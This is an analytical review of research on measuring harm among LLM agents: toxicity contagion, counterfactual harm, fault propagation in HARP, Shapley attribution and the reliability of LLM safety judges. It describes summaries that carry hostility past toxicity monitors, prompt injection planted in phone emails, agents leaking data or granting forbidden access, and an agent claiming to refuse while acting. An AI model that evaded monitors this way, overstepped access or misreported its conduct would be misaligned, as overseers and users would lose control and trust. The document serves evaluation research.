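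Toxic posts and comments might cluster for reasons other than agents adopting toxicity from each other. More than a third of the political items were toxic, compared with 0.5% of those about technology, so a political post and a political comment will often share the label anyway. The method adds to this because embeddings place texts on the same subject close together, so a comment may get the same label as the post because of its subject. Ten accounts out of about 30,500 also produced a fifth of everything labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, so a few accounts could be responsible for much of any pattern.

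Moltbook gives hardly any evidence about persistence. In 85.6% of its conversations, no reply received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

The same labels show the pattern of the polite fraud on a larger scale. Among items about economics, 0.16% were labeled toxic, but 48.46% were labeled malicious, a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. The malicious share may be too high, since honest posts about crypto tokens resemble dishonest ones. Still, someone who tracked only insults on Moltbook would have rated economics one of its cleanest subjects.

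Both platform studies depend on automatic labels, and another labeller might have found a different pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested this on human discussions. In a collection of Wikipedia conversations, the share of comments that human raters marked as attacks fell by 2.51 percentage points with each doubling of the thread's size. When the language model Haiku labelled the comments for toxicity, the share rose by 0.75 points per doubling. Some of the gap arises because attacks and toxicity are not quite the same, but a small amount of random labelling error would not reverse the trend.

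### Changing only the first agent

An experimenter can keep the topic and the other agents the same and vary how one agent behaves. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) was an early example. It used a simulated prison modelled on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. One agent played a guard and the other a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers told the guard to be abusive or respectful and the prisoner to be rebellious or peaceful, or left both personalities blank. They generated 2,000 conversations of 19 messages each. The ToxiGen-RoBERTa classifier scored toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored harassment and violence, all with a cut-off of 0.5. Two of the five language models kept failing at the task, for example by switching roles, which left 993 usable conversations from the other three.

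The share of toxic messages was about 38 percentage points higher with an abusive guard than with a respectful one. Much of this difference is just the guard following its instructions. But the guard's personality also had a significant effect on the prisoner's messages. Neither agent could see the other's instructions, so this effect can only have come through the guard's messages.

Campedelli and colleagues also looked for influence from message to message with Granger tests, which check whether one agent's score helps predict the other's next score. The tests were significant in no more than a quarter of the conversations in any scenario, and the researchers concluded that there was no action-and-reaction pattern. That conclusion seems too strong. Nineteen messages are very few for such a test, and the scores of a guard who is abusive throughout barely vary, which makes influence hard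 to detect. The contrast between assigned personalities is better evidence, and it suggests some influence.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made a much more tightly controlled comparison in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. Each of their 200 tests starts from a post on Reddit's politics forum that Detoxify did not rate as toxic. A first agent replies to the post and other agents continue the thread. The researchers run each thread twice with the same post, order of agents and random seed, instructing the first agent to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later agents are told only to act as engaged users. The effect is the difference between the two runs in the average Detoxify score of the later agents' messages.

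In a simple chain where later agents could read the whole thread, the average toxicity score was 0.269 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one, a difference of 0.268. Both runs had the same subject, and the researchers fixed who answered whom, so neither the subject nor the choice to reply can explain the difference. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini, the model they used here, adopts the tone of earlier messages in short political arguments. The difference does not mean that 26.8% of the messages were toxic, because a few very hostile messages can raise the average.

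The design also gives agents no option to ignore an insult. On a real platform, an agent might ignore it, and then the toxicity would not pass on. The difference fell to 0.025 in a layout where five agents answered each message instead of one.

Wang and colleagues then varied what the later agents could read. In one arrangement, these agents read a running summary of the discussion, which the same model updated after each message. Many agent systems use such summaries to avoid storing everything. All the figures below are for the chain.

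| What later agents could read | Average rise in their scores | Score of the last message after a hostile start |
|---|---|---|
| The whole thread | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| The previous message only | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| The previous message and a summary | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| The summary only | 0.012 | 0.033 |

The second and third rows are the most useful for judging persistence. The average rise is almost the same in both, but the hostility had nearly gone by the last message without a summary and was still there with one. The chain was only four steps deep, so this shows persistence over a few messages, not over days of work.

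### Hostility in a clean summary

Every one of those summaries got a Detoxify score below 0.5, including those written after a hostile start, so a monitor that scored them would have flagged none of them. In one illustration, the summary reads "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement", which contains no insult. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering, and they measure it with the sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG). They keep only the cases where the summary scored below the cut-off, then subtract the next message's average score after a constructive start from its average score after a hostile one. The result was 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140.

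This figure overstates the effect of the summary alone, because the agents in that test could also read the previous message, including its insults. When they could read only the summary, the gap was 0.097.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. When agents could read only the summary, the average rise in toxicity across the later messages was reportedly 0.012, yet 5% of those messages scored 0.68 or more. That 5% alone would bring the average to at least 0.034, so either the constructive runs were also unusually toxic or one of the figures is wrong. Wang and colleagues also report that at least 99% of the summaries scored below 0.03, which is impossible if those from the hostile runs averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.5. The finding that every summary passed at the usual cut-off does not depend on these inconsistent figures, but the exact size of the hidden effect is uncertain.

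The effect also varied between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a hostile start raised later scores by 0.130 on average, but the sub-threshold gap was only 0.015 (standard error 0.008), less than two standard errors from zero. Llama clearly picked up hostility, but the evidence that its summaries carried any of that hostility is weak.

A summary that calls a heated discussion "heated" is accurate, though the word "laundering" suggests that it disguises something. The researchers told the summariser to record the key points *and tone*. A model that reads about a quarrel before joining it may well write something quarrelsome, as a person might. A summariser told to leave out the tone might pass on less toxicity, but in some jobs a later agent needs to know that a negotiation has turned sour.

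Wang and colleagues recommend cleaning messages before summarising them. When they redacted or rewrote toxic messages before storing them, the gap fell from 0.140 to below 0.001. When they rewrote only the finished summaries that scored too high, the gap was still 0.086. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because cleaning the stored messages also removes the insult that the next agent would have read directly. The larger drop is therefore not all due to better summaries.

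A score can be correct about the summary's wording and still be no help in predicting what the next agent will do after reading it. Wang and colleagues found the effect only because they had a second run to compare with, which an operator with a single log lacks.

### Agents and the people they imitate

An agent's toxicity can be compared with that of a constructive agent or of a person in the same position. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election, by having the models reply to the same tweets the users had answered. Some agents were given only the user's political leaning, while others were given the user's username, biography and 30 of their tweets. Perspective scored the replies, with a cut-off of 0.6.

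About 5% of the people's replies were toxic. Agents given only the leaning produced few toxic replies. Agents given the 30 tweets to imitate produced more, and those built on Google's Gemini and Gemma exceeded the human rate. The agents answered the same tweets as the people, so the subject of the tweets cannot explain the excess.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets the agent had seen. A reply's percentile is the share of those tweets that score no higher than it does, so a reply more toxic than 27 of them is at the 90th percentile. For nearly all the models, most replies were above the 50th percentile, and for Gemini many were at the very top. They call this tendency generative exaggeration, and they also found it in the agents' overuse of partisan hashtags and emojis.

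The ranking is weaker evidence than the comparison with the 5%. If somebody's 30 tweets all score below 0.10, a reply that scores 0.12 is at the 100th percentile but is still harmless. People may also reply to a provocative political tweet more sharply than they usually tweet, so a fairer test is to see where the person's own reply would rank.

The study supports the claim that toxic examples in an agent's context can bring out toxic language that a bare description does not. However, the agents were told to write like the examples' author, and each wrote a single reply to a human tweet. The study therefore measures imitation on request rather than whether agents pick up a stranger's rudeness, and no toxicity passed from one agent to another. The finding also makes the logs from Chirper.ai harder to interpret, because agents there play characters too, and some of their toxicity may come from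 exaggerating those characters, regardless of what they have read.

### Longer arguments as a measure of cost

Most of these studies measure only the wording of messages. Campedelli and colleagues also had people record whether the prisoner got the yard time or the escape. Conversations in which it succeeded were generally less toxic, but that does not show how much money toxicity costs. Mangold (2025) tried to estimate that cost in *The High Cost of Incivility*. In his simulation, two agents take opposite sides on a topic such as banning beauty contests, and each tries to convince the other. The debate ends when one replies "convinced" or when a third agent, the moderator, decides that they agree. In some debates, Mangold instructed one agent to be mildly toxic (sarcastic and smug) or moderately toxic (rude and belittling).

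Ordinary debates took an average of 9.40 arguments over 162 runs. Debates with a mildly toxic agent took 11.30 (20% more), and those with a moderately toxic agent took about 11.75 (25% more). Mangold treats the increase as a proxy for financial damage. In his example, one toxic participant makes a 30-minute meeting last 36 minutes, and the employer pays for the extra time.

The experiment tested only one of the several steps between the rude agent and the employer's loss. It inferred toxicity from the agents' instructions and didn't score their messages. It used the number of arguments to estimate time, although a rude argument may be shorter than a polite one. It then used time to estimate money, and two agents to represent a room full of employees. Even if each step is roughly right, the errors can add up, and nobody has checked the final figure against real meetings or bills.

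The instructions for moderate toxicity include dismissing the other side's arguments as idiotic or irrelevant. An agent that follows them will be slow to say "convinced", so some of the delay comes from stubbornness that Mangold built into the instructions. He could separate the effect of rudeness from that of stubbornness by adding an agent that is polite but just as dismissive. He had also planned a more hostile version, but dropped it because the models' safety filters stopped too many of the debates. Some of the milder runs failed for the same reason, and the missing debates may have been the rudest ones.

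A longer discussion is not always worse. For agents, two extra arguments directly require only some more text, which usually matters little compared with the decision at stake. The buyer agent that pays $400 for a service that does nothing might agree after a single friendly message, and that conversation would count as very efficient on Mangold's measure.

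## Harm as the difference between two runs

Mangold's measure leaves out what the buyer would have had without the sale. The buyer would have kept its $400 and still had an untidy list, so the sale left it $400 worse off. This reasoning follows what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. "Counterfactual" refers to the version of events that did not take place. To measure harm this way, an evaluator has to choose that version and then work out, or re-create, how it would have gone.

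### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) expresses the account as a formula. The formula uses a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned, and a default action, which is what the evaluator imagines the agent doing instead.

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − utility of what happened)

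The average covers every outcome the default action might have produced, given what the evaluator knows about the case. The "max" sets the harm to zero whenever the default would have been no better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment, 80 patients out of 100 recover.

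| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die (harmed) | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live (benefited) | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm per patient is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, and Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Expected utility alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either treatment, but they write that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. They suggest multiplying the harm by a number that reflects how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing it, then subtracting the result from the expected utility. With a multiplier of 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8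 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

No hospital record would identify the 10 harmed patients. The table assumes that Treatment 2 is just as likely to kill a patient who would have lived as one who would have died. The number harmed could range from zero, if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, to 20, if it killed only patients who would have lived. The recovery rate would be 80% in every case. A medical trial cannot distinguish these possibilities because each patient receives only one treatment. This is easier with software agents, since evaluators can often reset a simulated system and run the same request again.

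### Choosing the baseline

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default utility instead of a default action. On its definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them below the default utility and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. The default separates harming someone from failing to help them. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

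*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm as the gap between the actual utility and either the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. If the customary tip is $20 and a diner with only $5 leaves $1, the harm is $4, not $19, because the diner could have given at most $5.

Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default and get a harm of 20% for Treatment 2 and 16% for Treatment 1. Everyone whom Treatment 2 kills counts as harmed, including those the disease would have killed, because the treatment actually caused the death. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die, and 80% of those would have recovered on Treatment 2, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Treatment 1 was harmless under the other definition but is nearly as harmful as Treatment 2 under this one, although the same patients live and die in both calculations.

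They object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would be better than Treatment 2. That follows only if the doctor's sole aim is to minimise harm. The rule Richens and colleagues propose also counts expected utility. It scores no treatment at 0.5 and Treatment 2 at 0.8 minus 0.1 times the harm multiplier, so it ranks no treatment above Treatment 2 only if the multiplier is above 3.

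They also raise a stronger objection, that an action can never count as harmful when it is the default. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction counts as having done no harm. By the same logic, an AI agent that always followed its operator's policy would get a perfect score, however bad the policy was.

When harm is measured against a default utility, the result depends largely on which default the evaluator chooses. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich, so a default set at an ordinary standard of living would miss the harm. A default set at the full jackpot would capture it, but neither team offers a general rule for choosing the default. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an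 Agent?*, avoid the dispute by treating harm as a yes-or-no event that somebody else has already defined.

The $400 sale shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a working service would have been worth $500 to the company, and a rival fraudster was waiting to sell the company the same useless service for $450.

| Baseline | Buyer's gain or loss in that case | Harm done by the actual sale |
|---|---|---|
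| No deal with anyone | $0 | $400 |
| The deal as promised | $100 gain | $500 |
| The rival's deal | $450 loss | $0 |

Both teams reject the last row's implication that the seller did the buyer a favour. Beckers and colleagues compare such cases to that of a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him, where the heart attack is still what killed him. Their definition lets the evaluator hold some facts fixed while changing others. If the evaluator holds fixed the fact that the rival sold nothing, the buyer keeps its money in the alternative run and the harm is $400. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by leaving out the seller's effect on the rival.

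For an operator deciding whether to block the exchange, "no deal" is probably the right baseline, because that is what blocking would produce. A court setting compensation might prefer the promised deal as the baseline.

People can also disagree about which alternatives were available. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares the injury with the worse crash. Bob compares it with what would have happened if he had been warned, because he says he could then have steered around the obstacle. A formal definition makes it clear what they disagree about, but settling the disagreement still requires evidence about whether Bob could have avoided the obstacle.

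### The HARP experiments

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) used paired runs to study how a fault spreads through a team of agents. The researchers simulated a financial-services firm in which seven specialist agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, had jobs such as risk assessment, fraud detection and customer service. A router sent each request to the specialists it needed, and a gate at the end approved or rejected it. The researchers ran each request on the clean system, reset the database, and ran it again with part of the system disturbed. Wang and colleagues used the same logic in their matched conversations, but the agents in *HARP* were doing a job with a right answer.

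The researchers tested four types of disturbance: those that affected one agent, several agents at once, or information the agents shared, and those that took effect only after a delay. Each type had three scenarios of 100 requests, half of them meant to trigger the disturbance. The success rates for the delayed type correspond to only 16 or 17 attacks per scenario, so those results are less certain. The researchers ran every scenario under five defence settings, including one with no defence.

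For each run, the researchers logged which agents the router called, what each agent wrote, which tools it used, and what those tools returned. They also logged all memory reads and writes, any safety filter actions, the final decision, the state of the database, and the time and cost. They recorded their own changes in a separate log that the agents could not see.

Each agent then got a deviation score for how much its output differed between the clean and disturbed runs. The score is the average of three ratings, one from a fixed rule that compares numbers, names, wording and verdicts, and two from AI judges. The local deviation is the sum of the targeted agents' scores, and the global deviation is the sum of all participating agents' scores. Harm amplification is the global deviation divided by the local deviation.

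The researchers also gave every run an impact score, from 0 to 1, for how badly it handled the request, for example by acting on the wrong account or misreporting the result. These are the averages without any defence:

| What the researchers disturbed | Local deviation | Global deviation | Amplification | Impact score, clean run | Impact score, disturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
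| Several agents | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Shared information | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Any of these, after a delay | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Rahman and colleagues take the first row as their clearest evidence that a team of agents can magnify a small fault. But the disturbance with the highest amplification had the lowest impact score, and the most damaging one had an amplification of only 1.49.

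Some of this pattern follows from how the ratio is calculated. The global deviation includes the local one, so the ratio should never fall below 1, and it can rise higher when the researchers target fewer agents. If six agents all deviate equally, the ratio is 6 when the researchers target one of them and 2 when they target three. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that disturbing several agents makes the local deviation large from the outset. The gap between 3.91 and 1.47 is therefore weak evidence that a fault in one agent spreads more readily than a fault in several.

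### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose one disturbance produces a local deviation of 0.10 and a global deviation of 0.30, and another produces 0.01 and 0.06. The amplification is 3 for the first and 6 for the second, although the second caused a fifth as much global deviation. An operator who ranked disturbances by amplification would start with the second, smaller one.

Something similar happened in one of the HARP scenarios with a single disturbed agent. A defence called IntegrityGuard, which checks each agent's finished work against its task and its tool results before the rest of the team can use it, cut amplification from 3.44 to 1.52. But the global deviation was 0.55 with or without the defence, so the ratio fell only because the local deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.36.

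The defence cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6%. The local deviation rose, probably because IntegrityGuard replaces an unsafe output with a blocking message, which looks nothing like what the agent wrote in the clean run. If so, the score counted successful protection as deviation.

The measure itself has a problem, because deviation shows how much a disturbance changed a run but not whether the change was for the better. A disturbance might make the compliance agent more suspicious, so that it catches a mistake it missed in the clean run. The customer would be better off, but the deviation would go up. The clean runs did contain some mistakes, since their average impact score reached 0.13 in one scenario. The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids the problem by comparing how good the two outcomes are for a particular person.

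The HARP impact score comes closer to measuring harm as the difference between two runs, because each run gets a score and the evaluator can subtract one from the other. Disturbing one agent raised the score by 0.12, and the delayed disturbances raised it by 0.45. But the score measures how badly the system handled a request, and a customer's loss also depends on how much money was at stake.

An advantage of the ratio is that it cancels out differences in how strictly people or models score. If a judge doubled every score, the ratio would stay the same. In the experiments with one disturbed agent, the two AI judges put the average global deviation at 0.56 and 0.97, but dividing each average by the same judge's local score gives about 3.5 and 4.2. Amplification may therefore be useful for comparing two ways of organising the same agents, provided the same agent is the target in both and the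 evaluator also reports the totals.

Two clean runs of the same request will also differ, even if the database is reset, because the models' wording is partly random. The HARP protocol compares one clean run with one disturbed run, so its deviations include this random variation. Suppose five untouched agents would each deviate by 0.05 between two clean runs, adding 0.25 to the global deviation. If the local deviation is 0.10 and the disturbance does not spread, the ratio of global to local deviation is still 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5. With a local deviation of 0.01, it is 26. Averaging over many requests does not help, because deviations are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

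The remedy is to run the clean system several times and measure how much the runs differ from one another. In the experiments with one disturbed agent, the untouched agents contributed 0.65 of the 0.87. Only the part of that 0.65 above the ordinary variation between clean runs is evidence of spreading. Using the same random seed for both runs, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this variation but does not remove it, because after the first changed message the same random draws can lead to different words.

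### Two agents that leak the same file

Suppose agents A and B each send the same confidential file to an outsider at the same moment, and one copy is enough to do all the damage. An evaluator with a perfect simulator removes A and runs the system again. B still leaks the file, so the damage is the same. The same is true if the evaluator removes B instead. The measured harm is therefore zero for each agent, even though together they caused all the damage.

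Holding facts fixed solved the case of the rival fraudster, who in fact sold nothing. It doesn't help here, because B really did leak the file. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use gives a partial answer. It allows a combination of acts to be a cause, so the two leaks together caused the damage and each leak is part of the cause. This seems right, but it does not say how much of the damage to assign to each agent. (If A's copy had arrived an hour earlier, A alone would have done the damage, and B's copy would be like the cannonball.)

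The Shapley value, a method from game theory named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, does divide the damage. The evaluator starts with no agents, adds them one at a time, and records how much the damage grows as each one joins. After doing this for every possible order, the evaluator takes each agent's average. If the damage from the leak counts as 1, the calculation is short:

| Order of joining | Damage added by A | Damage added by B |
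|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The shares always add up to the total damage, minus any that would have happened with no agents at all.

This result depends on several assumptions. The evaluator has to know how much damage every combination of agents would do. Two agents have four combinations, counting the empty one, but the seven specialists in HARP would have 128, and each would need several runs to average out chance. The evaluator also has to choose a baseline by deciding whether to replace a missing agent with nothing or with an honest agent doing the same job, and this choice can change the shares. Finally, the method gives every order of adding the agents equal weight and counts only damage. If A leaked the file on purpose and B was following a forged instruction, each would still be assigned half the damage.

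An agent's share also shrinks as more agents join in. If ten agents leak the file, each gets a share of 0.1, although each has done what A did. An operator who blocked every agent with a share above 0.2 would stop both agents in the original case but none of the ten.

Now suppose that A leaks an encrypted file, B leaks the password, and the outsider needs both. Removing either agent prevents all the damage, so comparing two runs gives each agent a harm of 1, for a total of 2 from a single leak. Each agent's Shapley value is again one half. An operator who sees only these Shapley values cannot tell whether removing one agent would stop the leak or make no difference.

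## From observable signals to a probability of harm

Dividing up the damage makes sense only if somebody knows how much there was. The operator of a live market usually doesn't, and cannot rerun the $400 sale to find out, so the estimate has to come from evidence left by the one real run. An evaluator can inspect the state of the environment afterwards (for example, to see whether a file was deleted), ask a language model to judge the transcript, or count behavioural signals such as complaints and repeated work. The first two methods normally return a verdict of safe or unsafe, while SWARM, Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation framework, combines behavioural signals into a probability.

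### Checking what changed

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) applied both environment checks and a language model to the same runs. It gave agents 356 tasks in a sealed-off copy of a company's systems, with a working file store, code repository, browser and chat tool. Older benchmarks such as AgentHarm (2024) relied on simulated tools. In many tasks, the agent also deals with colleagues or customers played by another language model, some of whom want things they should not get. For example, a recently fired employee asks the agent to open up a private code repository so he can continue his project, and a customer tries to talk the agent into an unauthorised discount.

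For each task, the researchers wrote a short program that examines the files, databases and websites after the run. It returns 1 if a particular unsafe outcome has occurred and 0 otherwise. The result does not depend on what the agent wrote about its own conduct. For example, if a repository that should be private is now open to everyone, the program returns 1 even if the agent claims to have refused.

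The zeros are harder to interpret. An agent gets a 0 if it refused the fired employee, if it tried to help him and failed, or if it got stuck on a login page and never received his request. The program also finds only the outcomes its writer thought of. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes such programs as "precise but brittle", and Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that they often need several revisions as agents find new ways to be unsafe.

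A check on the final state also ignores how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) raises this limitation for agents that operate a computer for hundreds of steps. An agent that copies a confidential file, reads it and deletes the copy may leave the computer in its original state.

### Asking a language model

Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore also used an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output or actions. The judge, GPT-4.1, read the record of each run and a description of the unsafe behaviour. It then decided whether the agent never reached the dangerous part of the task, behaved safely, began the unsafe action or completed it. The rates below cover only the runs that reached the dangerous part.

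| Model behind the agent | Unsafe according to the program | Unsafe according to the judge | Judge said safe, program found harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.2% | 52.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 65.8% | 5.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.3% | 72.7% | 6.6% |

For GPT-4o and o3-mini, the judge labeled at least twice as many runs unsafe as the program did. This is roughly as expected, since the judge also counts unsafe attempts that failed.

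The row for Claude Sonnet 4 is more worrying. The two methods gave the same rate even though the judge missed harm in 15.0% of the runs. The judge must therefore have called another 15.0% unsafe in which the program found nothing, so the methods disagreed on about 30% of the runs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call disagreements rare, but they count only the cases where the judge missed harm.

Two experts then labelled a random sample of 100 runs by the GPT-4o agent and agreed 94% of the time. The judge's label differed from theirs in 39.1% of cases. The experts found unsafe behaviour in 71.7% of the runs, and the judge in 35.9%. The judge often treated an error message as a sign that the agent had never reached the dangerous part. It also tended to miss cases where the agent carried out an unsafe request without first saying that it would.

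These figures allow a rough conversion from a verdict to a probability of harm. Among the runs that the experts said reached the dangerous part, the judge called 27.4% safe and the experts called only 9.6% safe. Even if the judge recognised every run that the experts considered safe, the experts rated about 65% of the runs it called safe as unsafe, so a "safe" verdict in this sample meant a probability of harm of at least about 0.65. That probability is high partly because the experts rated 90.4% of these runs unsafe, and the same verdict would imply a lower probability for a better-behaved agent.

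### How often judges agree with people

Most of the newer evaluations report better agreement. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests how safely agents plan long computer tasks, *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday requests that involve images as well as text, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates its own test scenarios. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate Android phones and encounter instructions planted by an attacker, for instance in an email or calendar entry.

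| Evaluation | Runs compared | Automated verdict matches people |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Those on which two people agreed | 202 of 210 (96%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Those that a state check could not settle | 70 of 76 (92%) |
| *DailySafe* | A random sample | 269 of 300 (90%) |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Those on which two people agreed | 109 of 128 (85%) |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | A random sample, with "never reached the danger" as an extra label | 61% |

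The judges in these studies faced tasks of different difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank them. Leaving out the runs on which people disagreed removes the hardest cases, whereas Chen and colleagues kept only unclear cases. *DailySafe* used a much newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but its human check included a second look at each disagreement, which may have moved some human labels towards the judge's.

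How often people agree with one another also matters. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two people gave the same label to 128 of 160 runs (80.0%). The judge, GPT-5.4, matched an individual person's label 78.1% of the time, so it agreed with a person about as often as another person did. In *LPS-Bench*, two people agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97.2%). They had a separate safety criterion for each case, while the people in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* had to decide whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries throughout. The more specific criteria probably account for some of the difference in agreement, though the runs differed too.

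High agreement can also mean very little when violations are rare. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used a small open model to judge 54 outputs, seven of which broke the policy under test. If the other 47 all complied, a judge that always answered "compliant" would be right 87% of the time but miss all seven violations. On most types of output, the model did little or no better than a judge that always gave the most common label.

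Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in its own overall proportions. A judge that always gives the same label gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Ding and colleagues gave a GPT-4o judge a written description of what would count as harm in each task, and compared its verdicts with expert labels on 250 tasks. The kappa was 0.945 for a single agent and 0.864 for a multi-agent system called CoAct-1. The lower kappa may come from the small number of safe runs, which makes chance agreement high, rather than from teams being harder to judge. The single agent did harm in 73.0% of tasks, and a team built on the same model did harm in 92.7%. If the judge and the experts both found harm at about those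 rates, the kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 98% in each case.

### Runs in which nothing happened

Several newer evaluations use a judge only when necessary. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents working alongside people, uses judges only for questions that can't be settled by checking the state of the environment. Chen and colleagues first check the phone's final state, such as whether an email was sent to the attacker's address, and use a judge only for unclear runs.

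They also sort the results into five groups. The agent may carry out the attack, carry out part of it, resist it and finish the user's task, resist it but fail the task, or never reach the planted instruction. They leave the last group out of the attack success rate, which changes the results considerably.

| Model | Attacks carried out, wholly or partly | Runs that never reached the instruction | Rate without those runs | Rate if those runs counted as safe |
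|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 87 | 12 | 87/130 = 66.9% | 87/142 = 61.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 36 | 53 | 36/89 = 40.4% | 36/142 = 25.4% |

The small model MAI-UI-8B looks much safer in the last column because it so often failed before reaching the instruction. Some of its advantage may remain in the corrected rate if the runs that reached the instruction were mostly on easier tasks.

LLM judges can make the same mistake. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge credited an agent with handling sensitive data safely because the agent had never opened it. No data leaked, but the run gave no evidence of what the agent would have done if it had opened the data. This problem constantly affects scores based on the absence of complaints.

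### SWARM's five signals

Aiersilan and Savitt object that verdicts throw information away. If an evaluation gives 60% confidence that an interaction was beneficial, calling it "safe" hides the remaining 40%. SWARM instead gives each interaction a soft label, an estimated probability p that it was beneficial. It computes p from five signals.

Task progress runs from −1 to +1 and measures how far the interaction advanced the job. Engagement uses the same scale and measures whether the other agent became more or less willing to take part. The remaining three signals count how many times somebody had to redo the work, a verifier rejected it, and a monitor flagged the misuse of a tool. In the $400 sale, the buyer might send the customer list back once to be redone, an automatic check might reject the result, and a monitor might flag the seller for opening a file it had no reason to open.

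SWARM turns each count n into a score with the formula 2 × dⁿ − 1, where the decay factor d is 0.3 for rework, 0.4 for rejections and 0.5 for misuse flags. A count of zero gives +1, and the score falls towards −1 as the count rises.

| Signal | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rework (0.3) | 1 | −0.40 | −0.82 | −0.95 |
| Verifier rejections (0.4) | 1 | −0.20 | −0.68 | −0.87 |
| Tool-misuse flags (0.5) | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 |

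The scores for rejections and misuse flags are then averaged into a single "checks" score, which leaves four numbers to combine:

proxy score = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement

The result lies between −1 and +1. An S-shaped curve called a sigmoid turns it into the soft label:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × proxy score))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A proxy score of 0 gives p = 0.5. The 2 sets how steeply p changes with the proxy score, and it keeps p between 0.12 and 0.88.

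### Two worked cases

Aiersilan and Savitt give no worked example, so the arithmetic below applies their formula to two invented interactions. In the first, the seller does a good job. Progress is 0.8, engagement is 0.5, nobody redoes or rejects anything, and no monitor raises a flag. In the second, the agents exchange a message and move on, so progress and engagement are both 0, and there is nothing to redo, reject or flag.

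| Term | Good job | Nothing happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × progress | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.2 × rework score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 × checks score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 × engagement | 0.10 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| p | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Estimated harm, 1 − p | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The formula gives the empty interaction a 69% chance of having been beneficial. The interaction's proxy score comes entirely from the two terms that start at their maximum and fall only when somebody complains, so the formula counts the absence of complaints as evidence of quality. This is reasonable if a careful verifier inspects every job, because the absence of a complaint then means that the work passed, but it is weak evidence if nobody checked.

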